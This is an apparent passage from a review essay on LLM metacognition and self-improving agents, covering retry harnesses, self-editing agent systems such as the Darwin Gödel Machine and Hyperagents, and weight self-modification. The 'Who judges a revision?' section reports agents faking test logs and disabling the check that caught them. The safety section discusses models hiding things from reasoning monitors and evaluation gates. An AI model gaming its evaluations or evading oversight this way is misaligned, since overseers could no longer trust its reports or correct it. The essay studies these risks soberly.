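The ratings' contribution to the gain is less clear. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full harness scored 47.0% and a single attempt 44.0%. A version that retried the same number of times, but at random, scored 45.7%. With so few questions, the harness's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 57%, so this test can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of retrying. The ratings did help the harness decide when to stop. When it accepted a first answer, that answer was right 77% of the time, against 43% for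 random stopping.

The method may not transfer easily to other models. Of the nine models tested, only Sonnet 4.6 gave ratings that passed all the researchers' tests of sensitivity and calibration, though Opus 4.6 came close. Six others gave ratings that could separate right answers from wrong ones but were badly calibrated, which a classifier can partly correct. Gemma 4's ratings carried too little information to be useful. Even Sonnet's ratings hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. They were a poor guide to which attempt was best, so the last step of the harness hides them.

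A prompt can provide some control without a classifier. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) instructed two small models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work, following a cycle described by the psychologist Ann Brown. The models successfully corrected themselves three times as often. In blind comparisons, people preferred the resulting responses for trustworthiness and self-awareness 84% of the time, but a response can sound self-aware without being more reliable.

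### Models check where checking is easy

In these experiments, someone told the model when to assess itself. Li and colleagues studied what models do unprompted by comparing 450 samples of written model reasoning with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud about the same 30 problems. Some problems were like school word problems, others asked for a diagnosis, such as why a friend who is attentive in person takes a day or two to answer messages, and the vaguest were case analyses with no single right answer. GPT-4.1 marked where each of 28 elements of reasoning appeared, including checking a step, setting a goal and assessing one's own abilities.

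Every behavior that appeared in people's reasoning also appeared in the models', most of them more often. As the problems became vaguer, people talked slightly more about their goals and their own limits, and checked their reasoning about as much as before. But models talked less about their goals and limits, and checked their reasoning much less.

People monitored themselves more when they were less certain, while models did so more when an answer could be verified. Li and colleagues connect this difference with how developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. A model trained this way gets a lot of practice at recomputing a sum but little at checking whether it has understood the problem. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models at different stages of training.

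When people were heading for a wrong answer, their reasoning tended to become less coherent, and some said outright that they weren't good at this kind of problem. The models' reasoning was nearly as coherent when they got the answer wrong as when they got it right. They did check their work much less in the wrong attempts. The lack of checking may have caused the errors, or the models may have checked less on harder problems.

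People thinking aloud leave out steps they do automatically, so raw counts of each behavior are a poor way to compare them with models. The change in each group's behavior from clear problems to vague ones is better evidence, because it compares each group with itself. The comparison is also limited because the models were mostly open-weight ones from 2025.

Li and colleagues then told models how to approach each type of problem. They found which sequences of elements were most common in successful reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn these into instructions. For a dilemma, for example, the instructions were to identify the values in conflict, list possible resolutions, then trace the consequences of each. By default, models tended to start building a solution straight away, whereas successful reasoning more often began by picking out what mattered in the problem.

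The instructions raised the accuracy of the five strongest models from 59.0% to 64.3%. Their gains were larger on vague problems (9.7 percentage points) and largest on dilemmas (18.8). This suggests that the stronger models can use better approaches than the ones they choose for themselves. The five weakest models lost 3.6 points overall, perhaps because they struggled to follow a plan while solving the problem.

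However, the gain on dilemmas may be inflated. Dilemmas have no answer key, so the grader compared each response with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that wrote the instructions. A model that follows Claude's instructions may produce answers that look more like Claude's without being better.

### Testing a rule and giving it up

Changing approach also involves abandoning a belief when the evidence contradicts it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Some simulate things like plant growth, and others are games. The player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. The player then takes a test, which involves filling in a hidden part of the scene, spotting when a rule changes, or bringing about a target arrangement.

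The 517 human participants did better than all five models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. But the comparison favored the humans, because their score on each problem was the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts, to represent someone making an effort, while each model had only one attempt.

People and models explored differently. Resetting a world lets a player run a simple experiment by repeating the same actions with one change. People reset every world at least once, and they tended to replay similar actions afterwards. Resets made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, and doing nothing and watching made up another eighth. Together, the two made up less than 7% of every model's distinct actions. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds.

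In the hidden-scene test, some models also noticed that what they saw contradicted a rule they had learned while exploring, but still used the old rule for their prediction. Warrier and colleagues give an example from a model's written reasoning, which doesn't show how often this happens. The behavior is a clear case of monitoring without control. It also points to a weakness of in-context learning, since a model that has learned a rule from its context won't necessarily drop it when later text shows that the rule is wrong.

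Newer models are much better at exploring. ARC-AGI-3 is another benchmark that puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. A model that ignored the results of its own experiments could hardly do this, so the 2025 findings probably no longer describe the best models on such tasks.

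The scaffold may have helped. MindStudio's company blog reports that OpenAI ran the test with an adapter that apparently preserves the model's reasoning between steps, and that the older models in OpenAI's comparison had less favourable conditions. If a scaffold discards that reasoning after each move, the model has to work out again what it was testing and why.

### Accepting the first attempt

Most professional work lacks the quick feedback that games give on each move, so a worker has to judge when a draft needs another round. The benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used cover only questions with definite right answers, so we can learn little from them about how LLMs handle drafts that are mediocre rather than wrong.

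A model may fail to change its approach because it overrates its first draft. Even if it were good at starting again, it would have no reason to, and asking it to review the draft wouldn't help much if the review had the same bias. This would be a failure of monitoring, and a harness that acted on the model's confidence would also accept the weak draft.

This possibility is worth taking seriously. Johnson and colleagues say that LLMs struggle to judge the strength of their evidence. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, models did much less checking when nothing in the task showed whether an answer was right.

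### Monitoring that nobody can read

Some of this evidence may undercount how often models change their approach, because it relies on what they write. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model's written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answer. A model that can solve a problem without visible reasoning might also notice a mistake and change course without writing about it.

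This matters most for Li and colleagues' counts and for Cao and colleagues' use of length to measure effort. Short reasoning from a new model could reflect carelessness or checking inside the network. AutumnBench's scores are less affected because they depend only on what a player did. Hidden checking would be of little use anyway if it never led a model to improve its first draft.

### Would better self-control make AI safer?

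Johnson and colleagues believe that metacognition is the weak point of current AI and that improving it would make AI wiser. They define wisdom as the ability to deal with problems that no calculation can settle, because the goals conflict or nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with heuristics and other strategies, but these often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". A wise person therefore also has to manage these strategies by seeking the information they depend on, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking that the result makes sense.

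Johnson and colleagues give the example of a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows the patient's history better. She recognizes a gap in her knowledge and changes her approach because of it. They argue that an AI able to do the same would cope better with unfamiliar situations, explain itself better and be easier to cooperate with. It should also be safer, since it could anticipate its own failures and recognize when the stakes were high.

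Their argument bears on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. People disagree about values, and values change, so Johnson and colleagues suggest aligning AI with good ways of reasoning instead of with a fixed set of values. For example, a system might lean towards inaction when an action would be harmful by one of several conflicting norms. This approach still requires some value judgments, because someone has to decide which norms count and how cautious the system should be.

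They also warn that because developers usually reward a model's output in training, the model can learn to say what a wise person would say without reasoning like one. One remedy they propose is to have the model state its strategy along with its answer, and to reward it only if both are right. They also consider that no amount of training may be enough and that LLMs may need a different architecture.

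Some alignment researchers suspect that metacognitive skills are a large part of what LLMs still lack. These skills include pausing to recall what one has established so far and noticing that one wants a conclusion to be true. Experts have mostly practised them until they became automatic, so people rarely write them down. Text is full of examples of grammar and has plenty of examples of reasoning, but it contains much less about how to manage one's reasoning, so a model trained on text would learn that last. This could explain why LLMs can do one task extremely well and then make careless mistakes on the next.

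On this view, better metacognition would reduce errors, including persuasive ones that users are unlikely to catch, and make models less likely to agree with users too readily. That matters for safety because developers plan to use AI for alignment research, where a plausible mistake could do great harm. Better self-monitoring might also make a model's behaviour more consistent. A coding agent about to cheat on its tests could notice that cheating went against its instructions and most of its training, much as a person can notice an angry impulse and not act on it.

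The experiments give this view some support. Cao and colleagues improved a model just by acting on ratings it could already give, and Li and colleagues improved one by suggesting where to start. But gains of 5 to 10 percentage points don't show that metacognition is the main missing ingredient, and long-term memory is another candidate. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that general advances in training can close some of these gaps without anyone targeting metacognition separately.

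There are objections even if the view is right. A model that catches its own mistakes is more capable, and the same skills would speed up the development of more powerful AI. Good self-monitoring also doesn't give a model good values, and it would help a model with bad goals pursue them more consistently. Developers might have less reason to look for deeper problems in a model that behaved well almost all the time.

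Self-control could also weaken oversight. People currently learn a lot from reading models' reasoning, and a model with more control over its reasoning has more control over what that text reveals. It might also have some control over what researchers find when they examine its activations, since the models in the neurofeedback experiments could shift some of their own activations on request. Those models were following instructions, so the experiments are evidence of a limited ability, not an inclination to hide things.

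In Cao and colleagues' harness, a classifier with two inputs decides whether to accept an answer. A developer can plot all its possible decisions on a single chart and make it stricter by changing one number. Training could move that decision into the model's weights, where it might work better and on more kinds of task, but then nobody could simply read the rule. A compromise would be to let the model judge its own work but use code it can't edit to determine when to stop or call in a person. Lenat did much the same with EURISKO after H59 began to credit itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

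## Can an LLM agent rewrite its own instructions, tools and improvement procedure?

Cao and colleagues' harness starts every problem with the same prompts, classifier and model. An agent that can write to its own scaffold can instead save lessons from one task and start the next task with them, without any change to its weights.

Besides adding "use the calculator" to its standing instructions, the trader's agent could save a note about a bad bill, which the scaffold would retrieve from memory when a similar bill comes up. It could write a *skill*, a reusable procedure that usually combines a page of instructions with some code. Or it could edit the scaffold's program so that every multiplication goes to the calculator. Instructions and notes help only if the model reads and acts on them. The edited program runs regardless of what the model does, so it applies a lesson most reliably, but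 a mistake in it also does the most harm.

### One failure, from diagnosis to reuse

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) describes a complete case, in which two LLM agents each edited a copy of its own code over successive generations and could read the records of the other's latest edits.

In generation 5, one agent shortened its search results by keeping only the beginning and end of long lines, which could hide a match in the middle. In generation 6, the other agent used the record of that edit to change the tool so that each excerpt centred on the match. In generation 7, the first agent reproduced the failure, copied the repair into its own code and checked that the matching text stayed visible. Yang and colleagues later gave the final agents 269 programming and command-line tasks that neither had seen. On average, the agents used their text-search tools on 23.6% of these tasks.

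This is a full revision because the new way of searching lasted beyond the episode and applied to new work. The test showed that the tool no longer hid matches, but it didn't show that the agent had become better at its job.

Other systems learn from a batch of failures at once. In *Learn Like Humans* (Hou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an analyzer model examines every question the agent got wrong and records the type of question, the topic, the kind of error and the specific mistake. If one error led to another, it files the failure under the earlier one. The system then groups the failures by question type and topic, and the analyzer writes advice for each group, such as a pitfall to avoid or a check to perform. Larger groups get more weight in the new prompt. Finally, the system uses a separate set of questions to determine whether short warnings, hints or both work best for each category.

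The resulting prompt keeps the lessons for later use, but Hou and colleagues designed every step of this process. If grouping by topic were a bad way to find patterns, the agent couldn't try another.

### Who decides how the agent learns?

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, call a loop like this *extrinsic metacognition*, because people have fixed in advance how the agent monitors and directs its learning. In *intrinsic metacognition*, the agent controls this process itself and adapts it as it learns. The paper divides metacognition into three parts: knowing what one can do and which ways of learning suit which tasks, planning what to learn next and how, and evaluating whether the plan worked. A person or the agent can be responsible for each part. Because people program every agent initially, Liu and van der Schaar base the distinction on who makes the decisions during learning.

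Their middle case is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes each new ability as a Python function and saves it in a library, where later functions can build on it. It tracks what it can already do, assesses which tasks are feasible and chooses its next one. So it handles the knowledge and much of the planning. But people fixed the procedure it uses to explore and learn skills, and Voyager never evaluates whether another would work better.

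Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail in two situations. A loop may not suit a new kind of task, for example if it relies on checkable answers and the task has none. An agent can also outgrow its loop, as an athlete who first improved through simple corrections later needs subtler coaching. As evidence for giving agents more control, they cite Voyager, which did better than versions that followed a curriculum designed by experts. That result comes from one game and concerns who should choose the tasks rather than the learning method. They acknowledge that their broader hypothesis still needs systematic studies.

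Saving a lesson is also much easier than writing a good one. Chen and colleagues cite results from SkillsBench, a test of written skills, in which skills written by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by LLMs gave no measurable gain. Several newer systems try to improve LLM-written skills by testing and revising them, or by training models to write them.

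### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a 2025 system, the DGM, that tests each change to its code instead of requiring the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed. The system starts with one coding agent, which edits its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming problems, and the system stores it in an archive with its score. The system then picks an agent from the archive, not necessarily the best one, to make the next edit.

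On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the share solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, began generating several solutions and ranking them, and added a history of earlier attempts and why they had failed. The archive mattered because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them. The improvements also carried over to other underlying models and to programming languages the agents hadn't practised on.

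However, the DGM couldn't change how it generated suggestions for improving itself. After each failure, a model read the agent's code, log and test results and suggested one improvement, following a fixed prompt written by people. The DGM could get better at carrying out these suggestions, since that is also a coding task. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that getting better at a task improves self-editing only when both need the same skills. For example, an agent that learned to write better poems would be no better at rewriting its own code.

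### Making the improver editable

A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. Both are deliberately crude at the start. The task agent makes a single LLM call, and the meta agent is told little more than to modify any part of the code. The meta agent has access to a command line, a file editor and the results of earlier agents.

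Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's archive. For each agent that might make the next edit, the system computes a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10·(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the three best agents, and n is the number of working offspring the agent has. The chance of picking an agent is proportional to its weight. If m is 0.60, an agent that scores 0.60 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that scores 0.50 and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick it.

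They ran the system five times, for 100 rounds each, on two kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote the scoring rule for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised with a robot that had to walk forward, and the final test was to get its body as high off the ground as possible. The medians on the test tasks were:

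| Version | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improvement procedure frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM customized by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The most important comparison is with the frozen version, in which the crude original meta agent made every edit to the task agent. The full system did significantly better on both tasks, so revising the improvement procedure helped.

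In paper review, the starting agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and part of the early gain came from fixing that. Guessing would probably score about half, since one agent that accepted 99% of papers was right on 49%. The improvement in judging papers is therefore closer to 20 points than to 71. The median score with the frozen procedure was zero, so at least three of its five runs ended with an agent that got nothing right, presumably because they never solved the formatting problem.

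The hyperagents' lead over the hand-customized DGM was not statistically significant on either task, though with five runs only large and consistent differences would be. The hyperagents did nearly always find rewards that made the robot jump, while the customized DGM often found rewards that only made it stand tall. Matching a system that people had tailored to the tasks is still a useful result, because the hyperagents didn't need that tailoring.

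### What the improver learned

The meta agents began to keep records without being told to. One wrote a program that logged the score of every generation and computed whether recent scores were rising. It also kept a memory file with conclusions and plans.

This file records how the meta agent responded when an edit to the paper reviewer went wrong. Generation 55 had been right on 63% of papers but was too harsh, and generation 64 was more balanced, with 61%. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent concluded that the previous edit had overcorrected, and in its notes it blamed phrases such as "critical yet fair" for making the reviewer lenient. It wrote explicit grounds for rejection, told the reviewer to reject borderline papers by default, and recorded a target of 62% to 64%.

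The diagnosis is plausible, but the meta agent hadn't tested those phrases separately from the rest of the prompt. The record is valuable mainly because later generations could read what had already failed. It also changes how the system makes its next edits, so it revises the improvement procedure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the same criterion for recursive self-improvement: a change the system keeps must alter how it produces the next one.

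### Does a better improver work elsewhere?

An improver that had only learned about conference papers and robots would be of limited use, so Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, let it generate task agents for 50 rounds, and measured

gain = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0. Transferring whole hyperagents from the earlier runs gave a gain of 0.630, transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. Agents from the hand-customized DGM gained nothing, so the customization had helped with the original tasks without producing a better improver.

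This is the paper's best evidence that a system can acquire a general skill at improving agents. However, the starting score was again zero because of the output format, so some of the 0.630 reflects the ability to get a new agent working at all.

The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents with experience from the other tasks reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't significant. Earlier experience seems to have helped them improve sooner more than it raised the score they could eventually reach. The system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1% when it started from a grader that experts had built.

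### What stayed fixed

Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The underlying LLM was frozen throughout. The agents could not edit the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. The paper-review results may also partly reflect memorization, since the conferences' decisions were public and the LLM may have seen some of them in training.

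In a side experiment, the agents could rewrite the rule for picking parents, which started as random choice. In every run, they arrived at versions of a well-known method that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. The average score across the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the rule that people had written. The differences weren't significant, but the results show no sign that the agents could write a better rule than their designers.

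An evolved agent may also call the LLM many times where the original called it once, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare methods at equal cost. That omission could matter a good deal. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic changes to a harness didn't consistently beat spending the same budget on more computation per question. The changes also generalized poorly to new tasks.

### Learning from the editing itself

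The DGM and Hyperagents have to run every new agent on a set of tasks to evaluate it. SelfSearch, the system behind the search-tool repair, skips this step. During the search, its agents never see a benchmark task or score, only records of earlier attempts to edit themselves, including the reasoning, tool calls, errors and resulting code. The idea is that editing an agent involves reading unfamiliar code, finding faults and checking repairs, which programming agents also do in their ordinary work.

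Yang and colleagues ran two lines of agents for ten generations. They asked one line to look for missing abilities and the other to get better at changing course when an action fails or the evidence contradicts its plan. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the two final agents built with DeepSeek models solved 73.0% and 71.9%, up from 65.2%. The two built with GPT models solved 55.1% and 44.9%, up from 43.8%. The DeepSeek search cost $4.03. With more generous settings, one agent from that search solved 82.0% of the tasks, the same as the best of nine publicly compared harnesses running on the same model.

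It is less clear that the agents also got better at improving themselves. Yang and colleagues tested a version of their method in which the original agent did all the editing. With DeepSeek, average success on 120 software problems was 81.7% for the original agent, 83.8% for this version and 86.7% for the full method. With GPT, the corresponding figures were 75.0%, 74.6% and 76.2%. The full method's lead over this version is only about two to four problems out of 120, and each figure comes from a single search.

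Freezing the improver hurt performance far more in Hyperagents than in SelfSearch, probably because SelfSearch began with a competent coding agent and recent models, while the hyperagents started with almost nothing and had more to gain. Model strength matters in other systems too. *Dalek* describes STOP, an earlier program that improves other programs and then itself. STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

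One of SelfSearch's inventions was a tool that the GPT agents wrote for reading the long records of their own edits. They refined it over several generations so that they could filter the records and match each result to the action that produced it. The tool is hard to explain as ordinary task skill, because the agents never used it on the benchmark tasks. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts a changed improvement method as adopted only if it governs later attempts. This tool meets that condition, since the agents kept using it to study and edit themselves.

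### Giving credit to the right change

Suppose the trader adopts a new way of finding errors in her method, and her bills are more accurate the following week. The change may have helped, or she may just have had a quiet week with easy sums. It is similarly hard to tell whether a self-improving agent's way of improving itself is any good, because its results depend on where the search started as well as on how it proceeded.

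Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, deal with this by going back. When an agent proposes a change to its improvement procedure, their system restores the situation that prompted the change and runs the search twice from there, once with the old procedure and once with the new:

Δ = gain with the new procedure − gain with the old procedure

It also does this from a second starting point and keeps the change only if the average Δ is positive. If the old procedure raises the best score by 0.02 and 0.04 from the two starting points, and the new one raises it by 0.06 and 0.02, then Δ is 0.04 for the first and −0.02 for the second, and the change stays because the average is 0.01.

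They then checked how often this comparison agreed with the ordinary signal, which is whether the original search had gone well. The two agreed in 18 of 33 clear cases for household tasks in a text game, barely better than chance, and in only 6 of 24 for simulated science experiments. The comparison is also noisy because it used just two starting points and short runs, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a system that trusts the ordinary signal probably keeps many useless changes and throws away some good ones.

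Feng and colleagues' system also records every comparison, including those that led it to reject a change, and can use these records when proposing later changes. On the household tasks, one model succeeded 54.1% of the time with the records and 49.3% when the system made the same comparisons but didn't pass on the lessons. *MetaShare* (2026) identifies a related weakness in Hyperagents, which scores whole agents rather than the particular mechanisms that helped or hurt them. The next meta agent may therefore retry a change that has already failed.

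*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) takes another approach. It adds a forecaster to Hyperagents that estimates how a proposed edit will affect each task, so that the meta agent can revise the edit before testing it. The meta agent can also use the forecaster's past errors to rewrite it. This resembles a person learning how much to trust their own hunches about what will help.

### Who judges a revision?

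LLM agents have gamed their evaluations, as EURISKO's heuristic H59 did by taking credit it hadn't earned. Sakana AI reports that the DGM sometimes faked a log of tests it had never run, and that when asked to fix this, some versions disabled the check that detected the fakes.

Hyperagents keeps its evaluator out of the agents' reach for this reason. This prevents an agent from editing its score, but not from finding weaknesses in what the evaluator measures. The score can also reward the wrong thing. The paper-reviewing agents learned to predict human reviewers' decisions, so if those decisions were biased, agents with better scores reproduce the bias more closely.

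A fixed evaluator also becomes less useful as the agents improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but a new evaluator takes over only after passing a check against known correct answers, which the evaluators can't influence. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scores agents on how well they do AI research, instead of using ordinary programming as a stand-in.

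*Infinity Machine* (2026) has one of the more detailed sets of rules. Its meta agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, proposes one limited edit at a time and states the evidence, the suspected cause and which tasks the edit should fix. Code that the agent can't change then applies these conditions:

- The edit may touch at most 12 files, all of them in the part of the system that is open to change.
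- The score may not fall by more than 0.03, either on the tasks that guided the edit or on a separate set.
- The new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the old one.
- If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

A meta agent whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns. The last condition is unusual because it flags very large gains as suspicious. The jump in paper review would have triggered it if it had come in a single step, and a reviewer would have seen that much of the gain came from formatting.

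People who build these systems generally want humans to stay involved but differ on how. Liu and van der Schaar suggest that people set the goals and limits and let the agent manage its learning within them, or hand over control gradually as they come to trust the agent. They argue that an agent in full control of its learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want, while constant human supervision would be too slow. They also call for hard limits on unsafe behaviour, continued checks of what the agent is trying to learn, and tools that let people trace why it changed itself.

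Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without general internet access, limited the agents' time and computing power, and released the logs. They warn that such systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. Chen and colleagues find that in most current research, an automatic signal determines whether each change is kept, and people review the outcomes. They consider lasting changes riskier than single mistakes because a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread to other agents. They also cite work in which safety deteriorated without an attacker.

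Automatic gates keep the reviewers' job manageable by filtering the edits they see, but this also limits what the reviewers can catch. Under Infinity Machine's scoring rules, an edit that made an agent slightly better at its tasks but less likely to report its failures would go through without review, unless one of the tasks tested for honesty.

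## Can a model revise the heuristics stored in its weights?

The agents that rewrote their own code didn't change the weights of the model inside them. An instruction to use the calculator doesn't change the weights either, so the model bypasses its rounding habit but still has it. Removing the habit requires changing the weights, and none of those billions of numbers is labeled "round to the nearest ten". Training can still change the habit because it doesn't require locating it first.

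### How training changes a rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose a model is careless with units. When a developer asks how far a car goes in 10 seconds at 72 kilometres per hour, the model usually multiplies the two numbers and answers 720 metres. Sometimes it first converts the speed to 20 metres per second and gets the right answer, 200 metres. The developer wants it to check the units every time.

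She can use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and the program compares each answer with the rest of the group:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers convert the speed and only those two are right, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an *advantage* A of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The program uses these to adjust the weights θ:

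θ ← θ + α · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x)

He and Lieder used the same kind of rule to model people learning to plan, but their model had at most 63 weights. Here yᵢ is one of the answers to the question x, and the *gradient* ∇ ln π is again the direction that makes yᵢ more likely. The rule makes right answers, which have positive advantages, more likely and wrong answers less likely.

This training is crude because, as *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out, every part of an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless opening phrase in a right answer is reinforced as much as the conversion. Over thousands of problems, the habit of converting grows much faster, because conversions appear mostly in right answers while pointless phrases appear in both right and wrong ones. The model may then convert pounds to kilograms in a problem it has never seen, which is why this change counts as revising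 a heuristic.

If the model never converts the speed, all eight answers get a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem it always gets wrong, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

### STaR: learning from one's own successes

An early method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, ran into the same problem. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a few examples of step-by-step reasoning, and a large set of questions with known answers. The model reasoned through the questions, and a filter kept only the reasoning that reached the right answer. The researchers finetuned the original model on this reasoning, had the new version try the questions again, and repeated the cycle until performance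 stopped improving.

The model stopped improving once it solved no new questions, so the researchers added a second step. When the model failed a question, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. For example, they could tell the model that people put their grapes in a grocery cart just before checking out, and ask it to explain why. They then trained the model on the explanation with the hint removed.

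GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. It had scored 60.0% when trained to give answers without reasoning, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. GPT-J initially got less than 1% of two-digit additions right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right.

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. A model that rounds to the nearest ten will get 20 × 30 right, and the filter will keep its reasoning. If most of the practice problems used round numbers, STaR would strengthen the rounding habit that costs the trader money.

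*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, counts STaR among the precursors to today's reasoning models, although not all of these methods were strictly reinforcement learning.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own lessons

In STaR, the model influences what it learns only by producing the attempts. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that gives the model more control. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it. Training code finetunes the model on the notes, and the updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. The researchers repeated this with several sets of notes for each passage and trained the model to write notes more like the set that had helped most.

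The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages. Training on the passages alone raised its score only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own notes raised it to 39.7%, and using notes by the much stronger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes, Qwen scored 47.0% with its own notes, slightly higher than with GPT-4.1's. The improvement also carried over to learning 200 passages at once, although the model had practised on one at a time.

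The model learns mostly facts here, but SEAL also revises how the model writes notes. That is a heuristic for learning, so the model has changed part of its own improvement procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL's model chooses training data and settings, but the update method is fixed. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage it practises on, and testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds.

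### Training during use

Some systems update their weights while working on a task, which is called *test-time training*. Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL with this method, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The system makes extra examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids, trains briefly on them, and then attempts the test grid.

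SEAL's model chose which of these changes to make, how fast to learn and how long to train. Without any training, the model (Llama 3.2, with a billion weights) solved none of the test puzzles. With its own initial choices, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, and this rose to 72.5% after it learned to make better choices. With settings chosen by people, it solved every puzzle. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with good settings.

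This kind of weight change is made for one puzzle and normally isn't kept afterward. It is a temporary revision, much like learning from examples in the context, except that it happens in the weights.

### A model that edits its weights directly

In all these methods, separate training code works out how to change the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), the model worked out the changes itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked gradients, so the model had to write code that changed the weights directly.

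In one session, the model saw that 80.5% of its answers had hit the length limit, but that 96% of those it finished were correct. It concluded that its reasoning was sound and that it was failing to stop. It then compared its activations on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction that separated the two, and weakened that direction in some of its later layers. This made things worse, so it moved to an earlier layer and made a much smaller change:

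W ← W − 0.05 · u · uᵀ · W

W is a table of weights that determines what the layer passes on, and u is the direction. The formula removes 5% of the layer's output along u and leaves the rest unchanged. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions in which they also showed the model the result of one test on reserved problems before it decided whether to submit its edit. It withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best of these raised accuracy to 63.8%.

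These edits revise a heuristic, since they last and help on new problems. They improved the model's ability to finish a problem more than its mathematics. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The model found the fault by reading its activations with code, as an outside researcher would, so it didn't need to introspect.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight version made no edits, and the next two sizes ruined their own performance by adding random noise to their weights. One model's score fell from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they tested only one family of models and ran few sessions at each size. Each session also began from the original weights, so edits didn't accumulate across sessions.

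The methods divide the work differently:

| Method | What marks the attempts | Who chooses what to learn | What applies the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Answer key | A fixed filter | Training code |
| SEAL on passages | Questions with known answers | The model, by writing notes | Training code |
| SEAL on ARC puzzles | The correct answer for the test grid | The model, from a list of options | Training code |
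| Direct editing | Marked practice problems | The model | Code the model writes |

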